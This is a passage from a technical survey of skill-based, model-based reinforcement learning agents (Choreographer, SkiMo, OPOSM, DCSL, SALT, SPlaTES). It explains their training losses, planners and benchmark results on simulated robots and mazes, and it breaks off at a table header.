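3. Pick that state with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest code. A state three times as far away is nine times as likely to become the new code.

In image-based tests with more than 32 codes, the share of unused codes fell to about zero within 10,000 training steps. The method also worked with 512 codes and with waits of between 10 and 10,000 batches before replacing codes, but replacing them after every batch made training unstable.

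### A reward for getting there and for moving

Like DADS, Choreographer tries to maximise the mutual information between skills and what follows from them, in this case imagined trajectories of latent states. DADS estimates the two entropy terms with its skill dynamics model, while Choreographer replaces them with two distances:

r = (average distance from s to its 30 nearest neighbours) − (distance from s to D(z)).

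Here s is the imagined latent state, and D(z) is the state that the decoder reconstructs from the skill's code. The second part rewards the agent for moving towards its skill's region. With this part alone, the agent would do best to go there and stop. The first part gives more reward for states that are far from the others, so the agent keeps moving.

The skill policy and its critic train on 15-step imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. On Walker, codes that decode to an upright body produced something like walking, and others led to hopping or flipping. Many Quadruped skills repeatedly tipped the robot over. Mazzaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the skills cover many states but don't look natural. They got the best results with 64 to 128 skills. With fewer, the agent sometimes missed useful behaviour, and with more, the skills didn't get enough training.

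### Trying the skills in imagination

In fine-tuning, Choreographer adds two new networks: a reward predictor and a meta-controller with its own critic. They learn together:

1. Act in the environment, with the meta-controller picking skills, and store the rewards.
2. Train the reward predictor on these rewards.
3. From recorded states, imagine 15 steps in which the meta-controller picks skills and the skill policy turns them into actions.
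4. Score the rollouts with the reward predictor and the critic.
5. Train the meta-controller to pick skills that lead to higher returns, and adjust the skill policy in the same direction.

Like Director, Choreographer doesn't search when it acts, but its meta-controller can pick a new skill at every step. Mazzaglia and colleagues also tried skill lengths of 3, 5, 15 and 50 steps, which didn't improve results but often didn't hurt them either. With a skill length of one, the meta-controller is in effect choosing among 64 state-dependent actions, so it doesn't benefit from the shorter planning horizon that long skills can provide.

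### Results from states

For the version with numerical states, Choreographer learned from 2 million recorded steps in ExORL, a public collection of data from exploration agents. The recordings came from RND, a method that rewards the agent for states where it can't predict the output of a fixed random network. The table also includes CIC, a skill method without a world model, and the results that Yuan and colleagues report for TD-MPC and their own agent. All scores are relative to the benchmark's experts:

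| Agent | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 69% | 67% | 53% | 63% |
| CIC | 82% | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| Choreographer | 100% | 98% | 76% | 91% |
| TD-MPC without pre-training | 101% | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| EUCLID | 105% | 98% | 110% | 104% |

Choreographer did much better than RND with the same kind of data. But TD-MPC did as well on Walker without any pre-training, so a high score there doesn't require learned skills. Quadruped is a better test, and both pre-trained agents with world models clearly beat TD-MPC on it. The Jaco scores aren't directly comparable because Choreographer's version of the environment didn't provide the target's position.

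EUCLID gets its score with an MPPI planner that looks five actions ahead. Its world model has four prediction heads that share their first layers, and each head learns from data collected by a different exploration policy. At the start of fine-tuning, the agent tries all four heads on the task and keeps the best. With a single-headed model, it still scored 100.2%.

To test how much the meta-controller contributed, Mazzaglia and colleagues removed it, picked the most promising skill after the first 4,000 steps and fine-tuned only that one. Scores didn't change on Walker and Quadruped, where the tasks mostly need a single behaviour and one suitable skill was a good enough starting point. On Jaco the meta-controller helped, probably because having more skills available made the target easier to find.

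Choreographer learns skills in imagination, but it still needs data from something else that explores well. When it learned from recordings of random actions, or of an exploration method that had barely moved around on Quadruped, its skills covered less and fine-tuning went worse.

### Results from images and with frozen skills

In the image version, Choreographer explored with LBS and learned its skills at the same time. It was among the best methods throughout and had the best overall results from 1 million pre-training steps onwards, although LBS alone remained competitive on Quadruped. For both LBS alone and another exploration method, performance on Jaco began to fall after 500,000 pre-training steps because the actor became a worse starting point. Choreographer avoided this by starting with 64 different behaviours.

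The meta-controller helped more here than it had with numerical states. Fine-tuning a single chosen skill gave worse results on Jaco at every stage, and on Walker mainly after short pre-training.

Mazzaglia and colleagues then froze the skills and trained only the meta-controller, which they call "zero-shot skill control". The meta-controller still learns from the task's rewards, so this isn't zero-shot planning. Performance fell on all three bodies. On Walker and Quadruped, the agent did about as well as the weaker skill methods, DIAYN and APS. On Jaco, it did much worse than with adjustable skills, because the arm has to reach the target precisely and the target can move.

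DADS's skills worked well without adjustment, but its tasks only involved walking to a point on open ground. Choreographer's 64 skills rarely included exactly the behaviour a task required, so its success came more from changing the skills than from choosing among them.

### Finding sparse rewards

Two further tests measured how often the pre-trained behaviour reached a target from image inputs without fine-tuning. The skill methods switched to a random skill every 50 steps, so these tests measured how widely the skills explore, not how well the agents chose among them.

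On Jaco's four tasks, only Choreographer and random actions found the target within 100 episodes in every run. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Mazzaglia and colleagues placed three sets of 50 targets around the arm. Choreographer found the most targets, followed by random actions. Much of the exploration learned by other methods made the arm worse at finding nearby targets, which fits with Rajeswar and colleagues' finding that keeping the pre-trained actor hurt performance on Jaco.

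### When a noisy reward predictor destroys the skills

Good coverage is useful only if the agent still has its skills when it finds the target. In an appendix, Mazzaglia and colleagues describe how fine-tuning could destroy those skills before then.

On Jaco, the true reward is zero almost everywhere. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the reward predictor and critic produce small values that fluctuate around zero. Training on these values tended to collapse the skills the agent had learned over 2 million steps.

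Suppose the predictor assigns 0.0003 to one arm position and −0.0002 to another. Neither position earns a reward, but the first has the higher predicted return, so the agent changes its skills to reach it more often. Even this small difference can change the skills substantially because Choreographer trains with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates so that consistently small gradients can change a network about as much as large ones. The agent updates its networks once every ten steps, so if it takes 10,000 steps to find the first real reward, its skills have already gone through 1,000 updates based on noise.

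The damage also makes repair harder, because the agent needs its skills to find the target, and only a reward from the target can correct the predictor.

The remedy, which Mazzaglia and colleagues call reward smoothing, works like a switch:

1. Until the agent receives a real reward of at least 0.0001, set every prediction of the reward predictor and critic to exactly zero. The skills then stay as they were after pre-training.
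2. During this time, pick a skill and follow it for a whole episode, so that the agent explores consistently.
3. After the first real reward, use the predictions and train normally.

This protects the skills only until the first reward. After that, the predictor still has very few positive examples and may be wrong about most of the environment. The threshold also has to suit the task. If the reward consists only of penalties, for example, the agent would never start learning. Mazzaglia and colleagues don't report scores with and without the remedy, so it's unclear how often the collapse happened or how much it reduced performance.

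Freezing the skills would also prevent the collapse, but they performed worse when frozen. Dyna-MPC keeps its 64 highest-scoring plans even when their scores differ only by noise, so noise can also determine which action it chooses. But a bad search affects only one decision and doesn't change the skills themselves, as training on the same noise does. Noise can still affect Dyna-MPC's actor and critic, because they train on predicted rewards.

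### Changing the body or skipping fine-tuning

Scores on the original benchmark are now near or above 100%, so it no longer separates good methods well. Rajeswar and colleagues asked for new benchmarks in which the environment changes between pre-training and fine-tuning. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2024) created such a test in *PEAC* by varying the mass of Walker and Quadruped and the damping of Quadruped's movements. Agents pre-train and fine-tune on several versions of a body, then perform the same task with versions they have never controlled.

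Their method, PEAC, trains a network to guess from the agent's behaviour which body it has. The agent earns a bonus of log p(e) − log q(e | τ), where p(e) is how common body e is and q(e | τ) is the probability that the network gives it after observing trajectory τ. The bonus is high when the network guesses wrong. This sends the agent towards situations in which the network still has something to learn, or in which different bodies behave alike. All four agents below use DreamerV2 and images, and the numbers are average returns on unseen bodies:

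| Agent | Walker, new mass | Quadruped, new mass | Quadruped, new damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 464 | 400 | 500 |
| LBS | 658 | 731 | 733 |
| Choreographer | 688 | 682 | 725 |
| PEAC combined with LBS | 755 | 741 | 742 |

Choreographer beat LBS on Walker but not on Quadruped, so its skills gave no consistent advantage when the body changed. The returns varied by more than 100 points around most of these averages, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. All the new masses and damping values lay between values the agents had already experienced, so the test doesn't cover bodies outside the training range. Ying and colleagues expect difficulties with extremely different bodies.

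Another line of work tries to avoid fine-tuning. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 image-based tasks with ExORL data. Their method is one of several that represent each state by a list of features φ(s) and assume that any reward is roughly a weighted sum of them, r(s) ≈ φ(s)·z. The agent pre-trains a policy for many weight vectors z. Given a few states labelled with rewards, it finds the weights by linear regression and runs the matching policy. The weights serve as the skill vector, so the agent doesn't need a search or a meta-controller.

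Earlier methods of this kind worked well with numerical states but much worse with images. Sun and colleagues investigated why, using Walker's standing task. With images, the estimated rewards still rose with the true return, but the estimated long-term values followed it much less closely. The agent could recognise good states but was bad at judging which behaviour would lead to them. Training the image encoder to predict the next latent state and to infer which action caused a change made the value estimates follow the returns closely again.

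## SkiMo: predicting the outcome of a whole skill at once

Most of the agents described so far choose skills that last many steps, but their world models predict one step at a time. *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lim and Lee, 2022) introduced SkiMo, an agent whose skill dynamics model takes the state before a ten-step skill and predicts the state after it, without predicting the states in between. To predict 100 steps ahead, SkiMo chains ten predictions, whereas DADS chains 100.

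### Learning skills and their outcomes from recordings

SkiMo pre-trains on recordings of states and actions that contain no rewards, such as those of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. It doesn't practise in this phase, so its skills can only be behaviours that occur in the recordings. These parts learn together from ten-step pieces of the data:

- The skill encoder q reads the states and actions of one piece and compresses them into a skill vector z of ten numbers.
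- The skill policy π reconstructs each recorded action from z and the current state.
- The state encoder E turns a state s into a latent state h, and a decoder O turns it back.
- The skill dynamics model D predicts the latent state at the end of the skill from h and z.
- The skill prior p(z | s) learns which skills are common in the recordings when the robot is in state s.

The skill encoder and skill policy form an autoencoder with the loss

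L_skill = 2 · average of (π(sᵢ, z) − aᵢ)² + 0.0001 · KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ p₀(z)).

The first term makes the skill policy copy the recorded actions. The second keeps the skill vectors close to a fixed distribution p₀. The world model's loss is

L_model = ‖s − O(E(s))‖² + 2 · ‖D(ĥ, z) − E(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the recorded state at the end of the skill and ĥ is the model's own prediction of the state at the start. Training runs through several skills in a row, so the model learns to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions. Without the first term, the encoder could give every state the same latent vector, and all predictions would be perfect but useless.

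A third loss, KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ p(z | s₀)), trains the skill prior to predict the skill from its starting state s₀ alone. SkiMo minimises the sum of all three losses, so prediction errors in D also push the skill encoder towards skill vectors with more predictable outcomes. DADS also encourages predictable skills, but does so by rewarding the agent during practice.

### Choosing skills for a task

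During fine-tuning, SkiMo keeps the skill policy fixed and adds three networks. A reward predictor R(h, z) estimates the total reward over the ten steps of skill z. A value function Q(h, z) estimates the return from running z and then continuing with the task. A meta-controller, which starts as a copy of the skill prior, picks skills.

After the agent has run skill z for ten steps, collected a total reward r and arrived in state s′, it trains on

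L_task = 2 · ‖D(h, z) − E(s′)‖² + 0.5 · (r − R(h, z))² + 0.1 · (r + γQ(h′, z′) − Q(h, z))².

Here h′ is the predicted state after the skill, and z′ is the skill the meta-controller chooses in that state. The first term keeps training the world model on the new task. The meta-controller learns to pick skills with a high Q, subject to a penalty for deviating from the skill prior.

The discount γ is 0.99 and applies once per skill, so a reward 1,000 environment steps away keeps about 37% of its value. If the discount applied at every step, the reward would keep 0.004%.

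To choose a skill, SkiMo searches with CEM:

1. Draw 512 plans from a normal distribution over sequences of skill vectors. Let the meta-controller propose 25 more by imagining its own choices.
2. Imagine each plan, with one prediction per skill, and score it using R and Q.
3. Refit the distribution to the 64 best plans.
4. Repeat for six rounds, draw a skill from the final distribution, run it for ten steps and plan again.

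A plan consists of ten skills in the maze task, three in the kitchen tasks and one in the tabletop task. Choosing a skill in the maze takes about 32,000 predictions, as many as Dyna-MPC needs to choose a single action. But SkiMo plans 100 environment steps ahead, compared with five for Dyna-MPC, and each chosen skill determines the next ten actions.

### A maze, two kitchens and a tabletop

The tests used four simulated tasks with sparse rewards:

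| Task | Recordings | Reward | Longest episode (environment steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: steer a point to a fixed goal | 3,046 paths between random places | 100 at the goal | 2,000 |
| Kitchen: open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on a burner, flip the light switch | 603 demonstrations | 1 per subtask, in order | 280 |
| Mis-aligned kitchen: microwave, light switch, sliding cabinet, hinged cabinet | The same 603 | 1 per subtask, in order | 280 |
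| CALVIN, a tabletop: open a drawer, turn on a bulb, move a slider, turn on an LED | 1,239 recordings of undirected play | 1 per subtask, in order | 360 |

Reaching the goal in the maze takes more than 1,000 steps. The task in the mis-aligned kitchen needs transitions that rarely occur in the recordings, such as going from the microwave to the light switch. All inputs were numerical states, with 4 numbers in the maze, 30 in the kitchens and 21 in CALVIN. Shi and colleagues expect the method to extend to camera images and real robots, but they didn't test it on either.

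The most informative baseline is SPiRL, which learns similar skills and a skill prior from the same recordings but trains its meta-controller without a world model. In the kitchen, SkiMo needed a fifth as many interactions to match SPiRL's performance of just over three completed subtasks. It also learned faster in CALVIN. In the maze, SPiRL explored widely, but only SkiMo learned to reach the goal consistently.

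Shi and colleagues also combined SPiRL's pretrained skills with Dreamer or TD-MPC, which then had to learn a model over those skills during the task. The resulting agents often ran into walls in the maze and couldn't consistently complete more than two subtasks in the kitchen.

Dreamer, TD-MPC, DADS and LSP rarely finished even the first kitchen subtask. But they learned from their own practice instead of the recordings, so their failure is only weak evidence that predicting whole skills is better.

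### Which parts matter

The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of SkiMo at a time, are better evidence:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One-step world model, also pre-trained on the recordings | Struggles on all four tasks and never reaches the maze goal |
| Skills trained separately from the world model | Never finds the maze goal, and learns worse in CALVIN |
| Meta-controller trained without a world model | Learns more slowly and ends up worse on all tasks |
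| World model frozen after pre-training | Worse in the maze and kitchen |
| No CEM search | Worse in both kitchens and CALVIN, but learns twice as fast in the maze |

The one-step version is the most direct test of predicting whole skills, because it had skills and pre-training, as SkiMo did. Shi and colleagues attribute its failure to compounding errors.

In the maze, planning with CEM hurt performance, because the random noise it adds for exploration got the agent stuck at walls and in corners. The version without CEM still used the skill dynamics model to train its meta-controller, and it solved the maze. When the meta-controller was trained without the model, it found the goal but kept exploring instead of returning there reliably.

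Freezing the model probably hurt performance because the new task led the agent to states that were uncommon in the recordings. A zero-shot planner can't correct its model by training on those states.

### How long a skill should last

Skills of one or five steps were too short in both the maze and the kitchen. Skills of 15 or 20 steps did about as well as ten-step skills in the kitchen but much worse in the maze. The researchers say this is because longer skills have outcomes that are harder to predict, and because they are harder to combine flexibly.

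This fits the error bounds, by which longer jumps help only if each prediction stays accurate enough.

The number of skills per plan also matters. In the kitchen, short plans slowed learning at first, while plans of 20 skills, which cover 200 of the episode's 280 steps, made performance worse. In the maze, plans of one skill and of 20 skills did about equally well. Shi and colleagues suggest that short plans avoided accumulated errors, while the benefit of looking further ahead offset the errors in long plans.

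*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* uses a model that predicts the state many steps ahead directly from a whole list of actions, without using skills, like the multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues.

### Predicting 500 steps ahead

Shi and colleagues compared long predictions on 500-step stretches of recorded experience in the maze. They gave SkiMo's model the true starting state and the 50 skills that followed, and gave Dreamer's model the same state and the 500 actions. Then they decoded the predictions and drew them next to the real path. Dreamer's predicted path soon strayed from the real one, while SkiMo's stayed close to it through corridors and doorways.

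These pictures show individual examples, with no average error over many stretches. The two models also differ in more than jump length, because only SkiMo's was pre-trained on thousands of paths through the maze. A comparison with the pre-trained one-step model from the ablations would have been fairer.

In *Learning Temporally Abstract World Models without Online Experimentation*, Freed, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison between a whole-skill model and a one-step model, both learned from recordings, using a four-legged robot in a maze. They planned a sequence of skills and ran it repeatedly without replanning. The robot's real paths mostly passed through the places the whole-skill model had predicted. The one-step model's predictions quickly diverged and often went through walls. This evidence is also visual, but it comes with planning results.

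### OPOSM: planning without fine-tuning

Freed and colleagues developed OPOSM (online planning with offline skill models) at the same time as SkiMo. Like SkiMo, it learns skills and a whole-skill model from recordings, but it then solves new tasks by zero-shot planning. It has no reward predictor. In the mazes, a plan's score is the negative of the distance between the goal and the nearest predicted state. The planner uses only the states where skills begin and end, so it can't account for rewards in between.

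An agent that learns only from recordings can mistake luck for skill. Freed and colleagues give an example with three actions:

- A always earns 10.
- B earns 100 with a probability of 0.1 and −100 otherwise, which averages −80.
- C always earns −100.

If the skill encoder's input includes the outcomes, it may assign one skill vector to B's lucky results and another to everything that earned −100. The skill model then predicts that the "lucky" skill always earns 100, so the planner picks it. But the agent carries out B and loses 80 on average. Ordinary autoencoder training doesn't prevent this, because the correct and incorrect models get the same training score.

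OPOSM therefore trains the encoder to match

p(z | s, a) ∝ π(a | s, z) · p(z | s₀).

The encoder now infers the skill from how likely the skill policy was to take the recorded actions, so luck no longer affects the result. Training alternates between this step and updating the skill policy, skill model and prior. Compared with ordinary training, this raised success in the large ant maze from 58% to 70% and the score on one kitchen dataset from 21 to 65.

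SkiMo could make the same mistake, since its encoder also reads states along the way and its model's errors affect the skills it learns. But SkiMo keeps training the model on the actual outcomes of its skills, which should correct the worst overestimates.

OPOSM's planner uses CEM to search over vectors ε and converts each to a skill with z = μ(s) + σ(s)·ε, where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the skill prior in state s. Values of ε near zero therefore correspond to skills that are common in the recordings from that state.

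The table gives success rates for the simulated ant. OPAL learns skills from recordings but picks them with a learned policy and has no world model:

| Maze and goal | OPOSM | Planner with a one-step model | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, fixed goal | 78% | 31% | 81% |
| Large, fixed goal | 70% | 14% | 70% |
| Medium, random goals | 73% | 33% | 52% |
| Large, random goals | 65% | 30% | 36% |

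OPOSM's performance dropped only slightly when the goal changed in every episode. The comparison with OPAL on random goals is weaker than it looks because Freed and colleagues couldn't get OPAL's stronger version to work and used a version that imitates successful recordings instead.

Whole-skill prediction wasn't always better. In the kitchen, with complete demonstrations of the task, the one-step planner scored 67 and OPOSM scored 47. When moving a point through simpler mazes, both planners always reached the fixed goal, but OPOSM found a plan in 0.05 seconds, while the one-step planner took 3 seconds.

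OPOSM also separates how far a skill model predicts from how long the agent commits to a skill. In the large ant maze, each prediction covers 40 steps, but the agent replans after 10. OPOSM still succeeded fairly often when the ant was five times as heavy as in the recordings, while an expert policy without a planner failed completely.

### Skills that vary in length

OPOSM uses 40-step skills in the large ant maze and five-step skills in the kitchen. Even within one task, a single length may not suit every skill, because picking up an object may take less time than carrying it across a table. *Dynamic Contrastive Skill Learning with State-Transition Based Skill Clustering* (Choi and Seo, 2025) sets the length of each skill based on the recordings.

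The DCSL method also changes what counts as the same skill. Grasping an object on the left takes different motor commands from grasping one on the right, so an encoder that reads actions may treat them as unrelated. DCSL's encoder reads four states from each piece of a recording instead of actions. A second network learns a similarity score f(s, z, s′), which is high if state s′ occurs during skill z from state s and low if s′ comes from another skill.

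DCSL then adjusts the lengths:

1. Start with a length of ten steps for every skill.
2. From each sampled starting state, follow the recording for as long as f stays above zero.
3. Make this the new length, but keep it between 4 and 30 steps.
4. Continue training, and repeat the adjustment every 20,000 training steps.

When DCSL acts, it runs each skill until the robot gets close to the predicted end state or runs out of time. Choi and Seo tested the skills with SkiMo's CEM planner and with a meta-controller trained without a world model. The table gives the average number of environment steps per task, so lower is better. In the ant mazes, 1,000 means that the agent ran out of time:

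| Task | SkiMo with CEM | DCSL with CEM | DCSL with meta-controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 311 | 1,000 | 454 |
| Ant, large maze | 994 | 1,000 | 672 |
| Kitchen | 206 | 262 | 165 |
| Pick and place, cleanest recordings | 54 | 76 | 80 |
| Pick and place, noisiest recordings | 193 | 85 | 64 |

DCSL did best with noisy recordings, where many actions had nothing to do with the task, but its planner failed in both ant mazes. Choi and Seo attribute this to the variable skill lengths, because plans with the same number of skills can cover very different amounts of time. Their value function also discounts once per skill, whether the skill lasts 4 steps or 30, so the planner gives little preference to the faster of two plans. In the theory of options, the discount depends on the skill's duration.

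SkiMo's results here may understate what it can do, because Choi and Seo limited all skill vectors to five numbers, or two for pick and place, while the original SkiMo used ten.

### What a planner can leave out of its state

OPOSM predicts the robot's full state, including every joint. SkiMo predicts a latent state, but this has to keep the same details because SkiMo's decoder reconstructs the full state from it. Many of those details no longer matter by the end of a skill. For example, the position of a leg in mid-stride affects where a robot will be in one step but hardly affects where it will be in 20 steps.

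*SALT*, by Huang and Freed, learns a compact latent state together with the skills and plans in that state. In preliminary experiments, it reached 71.7% of the goals in the medium ant maze without fine-tuning and 78.3% after fine-tuning in the environment. OPOSM had reached 78% there without fine-tuning, so a more compact state did not make planning more successful.

Huang and colleagues worked out when a planner can safely ignore such details. They started from bisimulation, a way of grouping states that are equivalent for decision-making, and extended it to skills. Two situations belong in the same group if:

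- the same skills are available in both;
- each skill earns the same expected reward from both;
- each skill leads from both to the same groups, with the same discounted probabilities.

They proved that planning over the groups loses nothing compared with planning over the full states with the same skills. They also proved that any grouping valid for short skills stays valid for longer skills made by running the short ones in sequence. A coarser grouping may also become valid, because only the states between the longer skills matter.

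To test this, they added noise to the latent state to limit how much information it could carry. They trained models with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps, and every planner looked 80 steps ahead. When the state could carry plenty of information, all skill lengths did about equally well. As the limit tightened, the planner with five-step skills failed first and the one with 20-step skills failed last.

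The longer skills also changed what the latent state contained. With 20-step skills, the latent state carried 56 bits, and a separate network could recover the ant's position from it with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. With five-step skills, it carried 121 bits, but the R² was only 0.90 because more of the information described the joints and their speeds. The theorem applies only to long skills that are sequences of shorter ones, and training didn't enforce this, so the experiments support the prediction but don't test the theorem.

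Huang and colleagues then planned over 15 skills at a time on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. Their agent has no value function and scores plans by the predicted chance of reaching the goal. Its average success over six tasks was 60%, second to the 71% of HIQL, a two-level method without a world model. The table compares it with ALPS, a 2026 method by Machado and colleagues that plans with a one-step model:

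| Task | ALPS's planner alone | Huang and colleagues | ALPS with a graph of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 57% | 77% | 97% |
| Ant, large maze | 29% | 49% | 93% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 26% | 45% | 89% |
| Point, medium maze | 30% | 95% | 82% |
| Point, large maze | 21% | 69% | 80% |

Planning over whole skills beat the one-step planner in all five mazes. But ALPS did better than whole-skill planning in four of them when it searched a graph for a chain of nearby subgoals and used its one-step model only to reach the next subgoal. A one-step model can therefore work over long distances if something else finds the route.

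## SPlaTES: skills that correct their own drift

SkiMo and OPOSM reduce compounding errors by jumping straight to the predicted end of each skill. Gürtler and Martius argue that this can't solve the problem if the environment is unstable. If a small nudge can send a robot somewhere quite different, its position 50 steps later is hard to predict whether the model takes one jump or 50. But if the skill reacts by steering the robot back to the intended end point, the outcome becomes predictable again. Their agent, SPlaTES (Stable Planning with Temporally Extended Skills), trains its skills to make these corrections.

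They give four reasons why a world model and the real environment drift apart, even when both receive the same actions:

1. The model makes a small error at every step.
2. The model lacks part of the state, because sensors are noisy or missing.
3. The environment itself is random.
4. The dynamics are unstable, so existing errors persist or grow.

Training the model better mainly helps with the first. A skill that corrects its course can counteract deviations caused by any of them, if it has enough time to recover.

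### What the planner needs to know

A skill needs a target to correct its drift. Matching a predicted position for every joint would be needlessly hard, so SPlaTES compresses the full state into an "abstract state" of two numbers for a four-legged robot in a maze, or three for a robot arm. An encoder learns this compression together with a reward predictor, which pushes it to keep whatever the reward depends on. Gürtler and Martius used a linear encoder because a powerful one could compute the reward and discard the rest. The encoder also outputs a separate "context" for information that stays fixed during an episode, such as the goal.

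To see what the encoder kept, SPlaTES trained another network to reconstruct the robot's full state from the encoder's output. The network mainly recovered the positions of the robot and the goal. A hand-designed encoder did only slightly better in the maze.

SPlaTES therefore doesn't need the hand-specified x-y prior that DADS used, but it does need a dense reward. In all the main tests, the reward was based on the negative distance to the goal, so it contained information about position at every step. With a reward of zero everywhere except at the goal, the encoder would have almost nothing to learn from. A value function could in principle supply the missing signal, but Gürtler and Martius found that one was hard to learn early in training.

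The skill dynamics model predicts the abstract state at the end of a skill, which lasts 10 steps for the arm and 50 for the four-legged robot. Its prediction is a mixture of Gaussians (a weighted sum of several bell curves), because one skill can have several distinct outcomes. Midway through training in the maze, the model gave every skill some probability of not moving the robot at all, which happens when the robot is stuck on an edge or its feet are off the ground. This probability mostly disappeared as the skills improved. The model also predicts the total reward during the skill and the chance that the episode ends early.

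The abstract state leaves out the robot's speed, which affects where it goes next. But the skill policy takes the full state as input and learns to reach the predicted end state from any initial speed. The planner can therefore ignore speed, provided each skill lasts long enough to overcome the robot's momentum. This fits the later finding of Huang and colleagues that a planner with longer skills needs less information about the robot's joints.

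### A reward at every step

DADS maximises the mutual information between a skill and the state one step later. SPlaTES instead uses the abstract state at the end of the skill, much as VIC did in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). Let x₀ be the abstract state in which skill z starts, and x a later one. The score φ(x; x₀, z) has the same form as DADS's reward. It is the logarithm of the ratio between x's predicted probability under skill z and its average probability under random skills. The score is high if the model predicts that skill z will end at x and that few other skills will.

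When Gürtler and Martius gave the policy this score only at the end of each skill, the agent's success rate in the medium-sized maze was only about 5%. A single reward after 50 steps says little about which steps helped. SPlaTES instead rewards the change in the score at every step k:

rₖ = φ(xₖ₊₁; x₀, z) − φ(xₖ; x₀, z).

Over a skill of K steps, the intermediate scores cancel, and the rewards add up to φ(x_K; x₀, z) − φ(x₀; x₀, z). The policy can't affect the second term, so without discounting, the best policy is the same as with a single reward at the end. In LayeredRL, a software library that includes SPlaTES, both scores use the same random skills (100 by default), so that differences between samples don't add noise to the reward.

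The skill policy receives the full state, the skill vector z, the starting point x₀ and the step number k. DADS's policy receives only the full state and z.

### Cancelling a push

Suppose a skill should take a robot three metres straight ahead in 50 steps, but after 20 steps something pushes it half a metre to the right. A DADS policy isn't given the skill's starting position, and its reward depends only on the change in position at each step, so it carries on straight ahead and ends half a metre to the right of the predicted position. The rest of the plan starts from the wrong place, and the error remains at least until the planner runs again.

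SPlaTES's policy has access to its starting position and the number of steps remaining, which is 30. If it moves left about 1.7 cm per step, it still arrives at the predicted position.

The policy's reward also encourages this correction. Suppose the model's prediction is a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the random skills' endpoints are spread evenly in all directions, so the average probability under those skills hardly changes. The half-metre offset then lowers φ by 0.5²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.5, and the policy recovers this by removing the offset.

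Gürtler and Martius tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that received one strong push while running a fixed sequence of skills, so the planner couldn't help it recover. In ten trials with each method, SPlaTES's skills returned the robot to its predicted path, while DADS's skills did not correct the offset.

Removing x₀ and k from the skill policy's inputs reduced the agent's performance in the medium maze by about 45%. This drop is better evidence for self-correction than the comparison with DADS, because the agent without these inputs still predicted the outcome of whole skills.

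Predictable outcomes don't guarantee stability, since a small change in the starting position could still lead to a very different but predictable end. Gürtler and Martius found that this didn't happen much in practice. They attribute the stability to the model, which starts as a linear function and tends to stay smooth while the skills learn to match its predictions.

### Two planners

SPlaTES runs MPC at two levels. One planner searches for the sequence of skills with the highest predicted return over the whole episode, and replans after each skill. While a skill runs, a second planner chooses every action.

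The planner over skills uses iCEM, a version of CEM from *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020). iCEM reuses good plans from earlier searches and makes successive random choices similar. In SPlaTES, this similarity keeps many candidate plans moving in roughly one direction, so they cover more of the maze than plans whose movements cancel out.

SPlaTES chooses actions with an adapted version of TD-MPC2, an agent that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 control tasks with the same settings throughout. Like its predecessor TD-MPC, TD-MPC2 uses MPPI to search a few actions ahead and adds a learned value for everything after that. In SPlaTES, the agent's reward is the change in φ.

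The longest plans cover 1,400 environment steps, which takes 28 predictions with 50-step skills. Each search needs a fiftieth of the predictions a one-step model would need to plan equally far ahead, and the agent searches a fiftieth as often. High-level planning therefore needs 2,500 times fewer predictions overall.

Skills also have to work one after another. A robot that ends a skill at full speed with its feet off the ground may reach the predicted position but be unable to start the next skill. SPlaTES therefore trains the policy at the end of each skill with the average value over all possible next skills. Using only the value of the skill that came next made training noisier and reduced performance by 15%.

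The drawback is that the robot becomes cautious and moves more slowly. The model then learns to predict this slower movement, which reinforces it. Gürtler and Martius suggest giving the policy the next skills in the plan, but haven't tested this.

### Learning skills with a model that keeps changing

SPlaTES trains the model to predict what each skill does and rewards the skills for matching those predictions. This can stall at first because untrained skills hardly move the robot, so the model predicts almost no movement and the reward doesn't push the skills in any consistent direction. SPlaTES therefore starts by computing the reward with a random linear model that assigns a different direction to each skill. It gradually switches to the learned model, finishing after 200,000 steps for the four-legged robot and 300,000 for the arm.

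As the skills change, recordings of their outcomes go out of date. Off-DADS corrected for this by weighting each recorded step by how much more or less likely its action had become. The weight for a whole skill is the product of the weights for its steps. If each of 50 actions has become 10% less likely, that product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the recording barely counts. Gürtler and Martius found that such weights didn't help, and instead trained the model only on fairly recent outcomes.

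This leaves the model with little data, because 100,000 environment steps contain only 2,000 skill executions of 50 steps each. The skill policy can use old data for longer, since the robot's body still responds to motor commands in the same way. As in off-DADS, only the rewards need to be recomputed.

When the skills were trained first, with random skill vectors, and then frozen for planning, the success rate was low. Planning during training takes the robot to places that matter for the task, so it practices its skills there. SPlaTES therefore doesn't show that skills learned without a task will be good enough for a planner to use later.

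SPlaTES also uses a fixed skill length in each environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* reports that most methods that maximise this kind of mutual information do the same. Gürtler and Martius found that the exact length had little effect on final performance, provided the skills were long enough. SPlaTES may tolerate long skills better than SkiMo did in its maze because SPlaTES trains its skills to correct themselves, though the two agents also differ in many other ways.

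### Barriers and detours

The tests used a robot arm that had to move a block to a target, and a four-legged robot in several mazes. In the harder arm task, a barrier stood in the way. In one maze, the robot had to push a block aside to reach one of the goals. All agents learned from scratch, with five training runs each.

These tasks contain traps for a short-sighted agent, because going around a wall can temporarily take the robot further from the goal and so reduce its reward. The table compares SPlaTES with TD-MPC2 on its own, with a version of DADS built on TD-MPC2, and with TD-MPC2 plus hindsight experience replay (HER), which relabels past attempts as if the place the agent reached had been the goal:

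| Agent | Arm, no barrier | Arm with barrier | Medium maze and maze with block |
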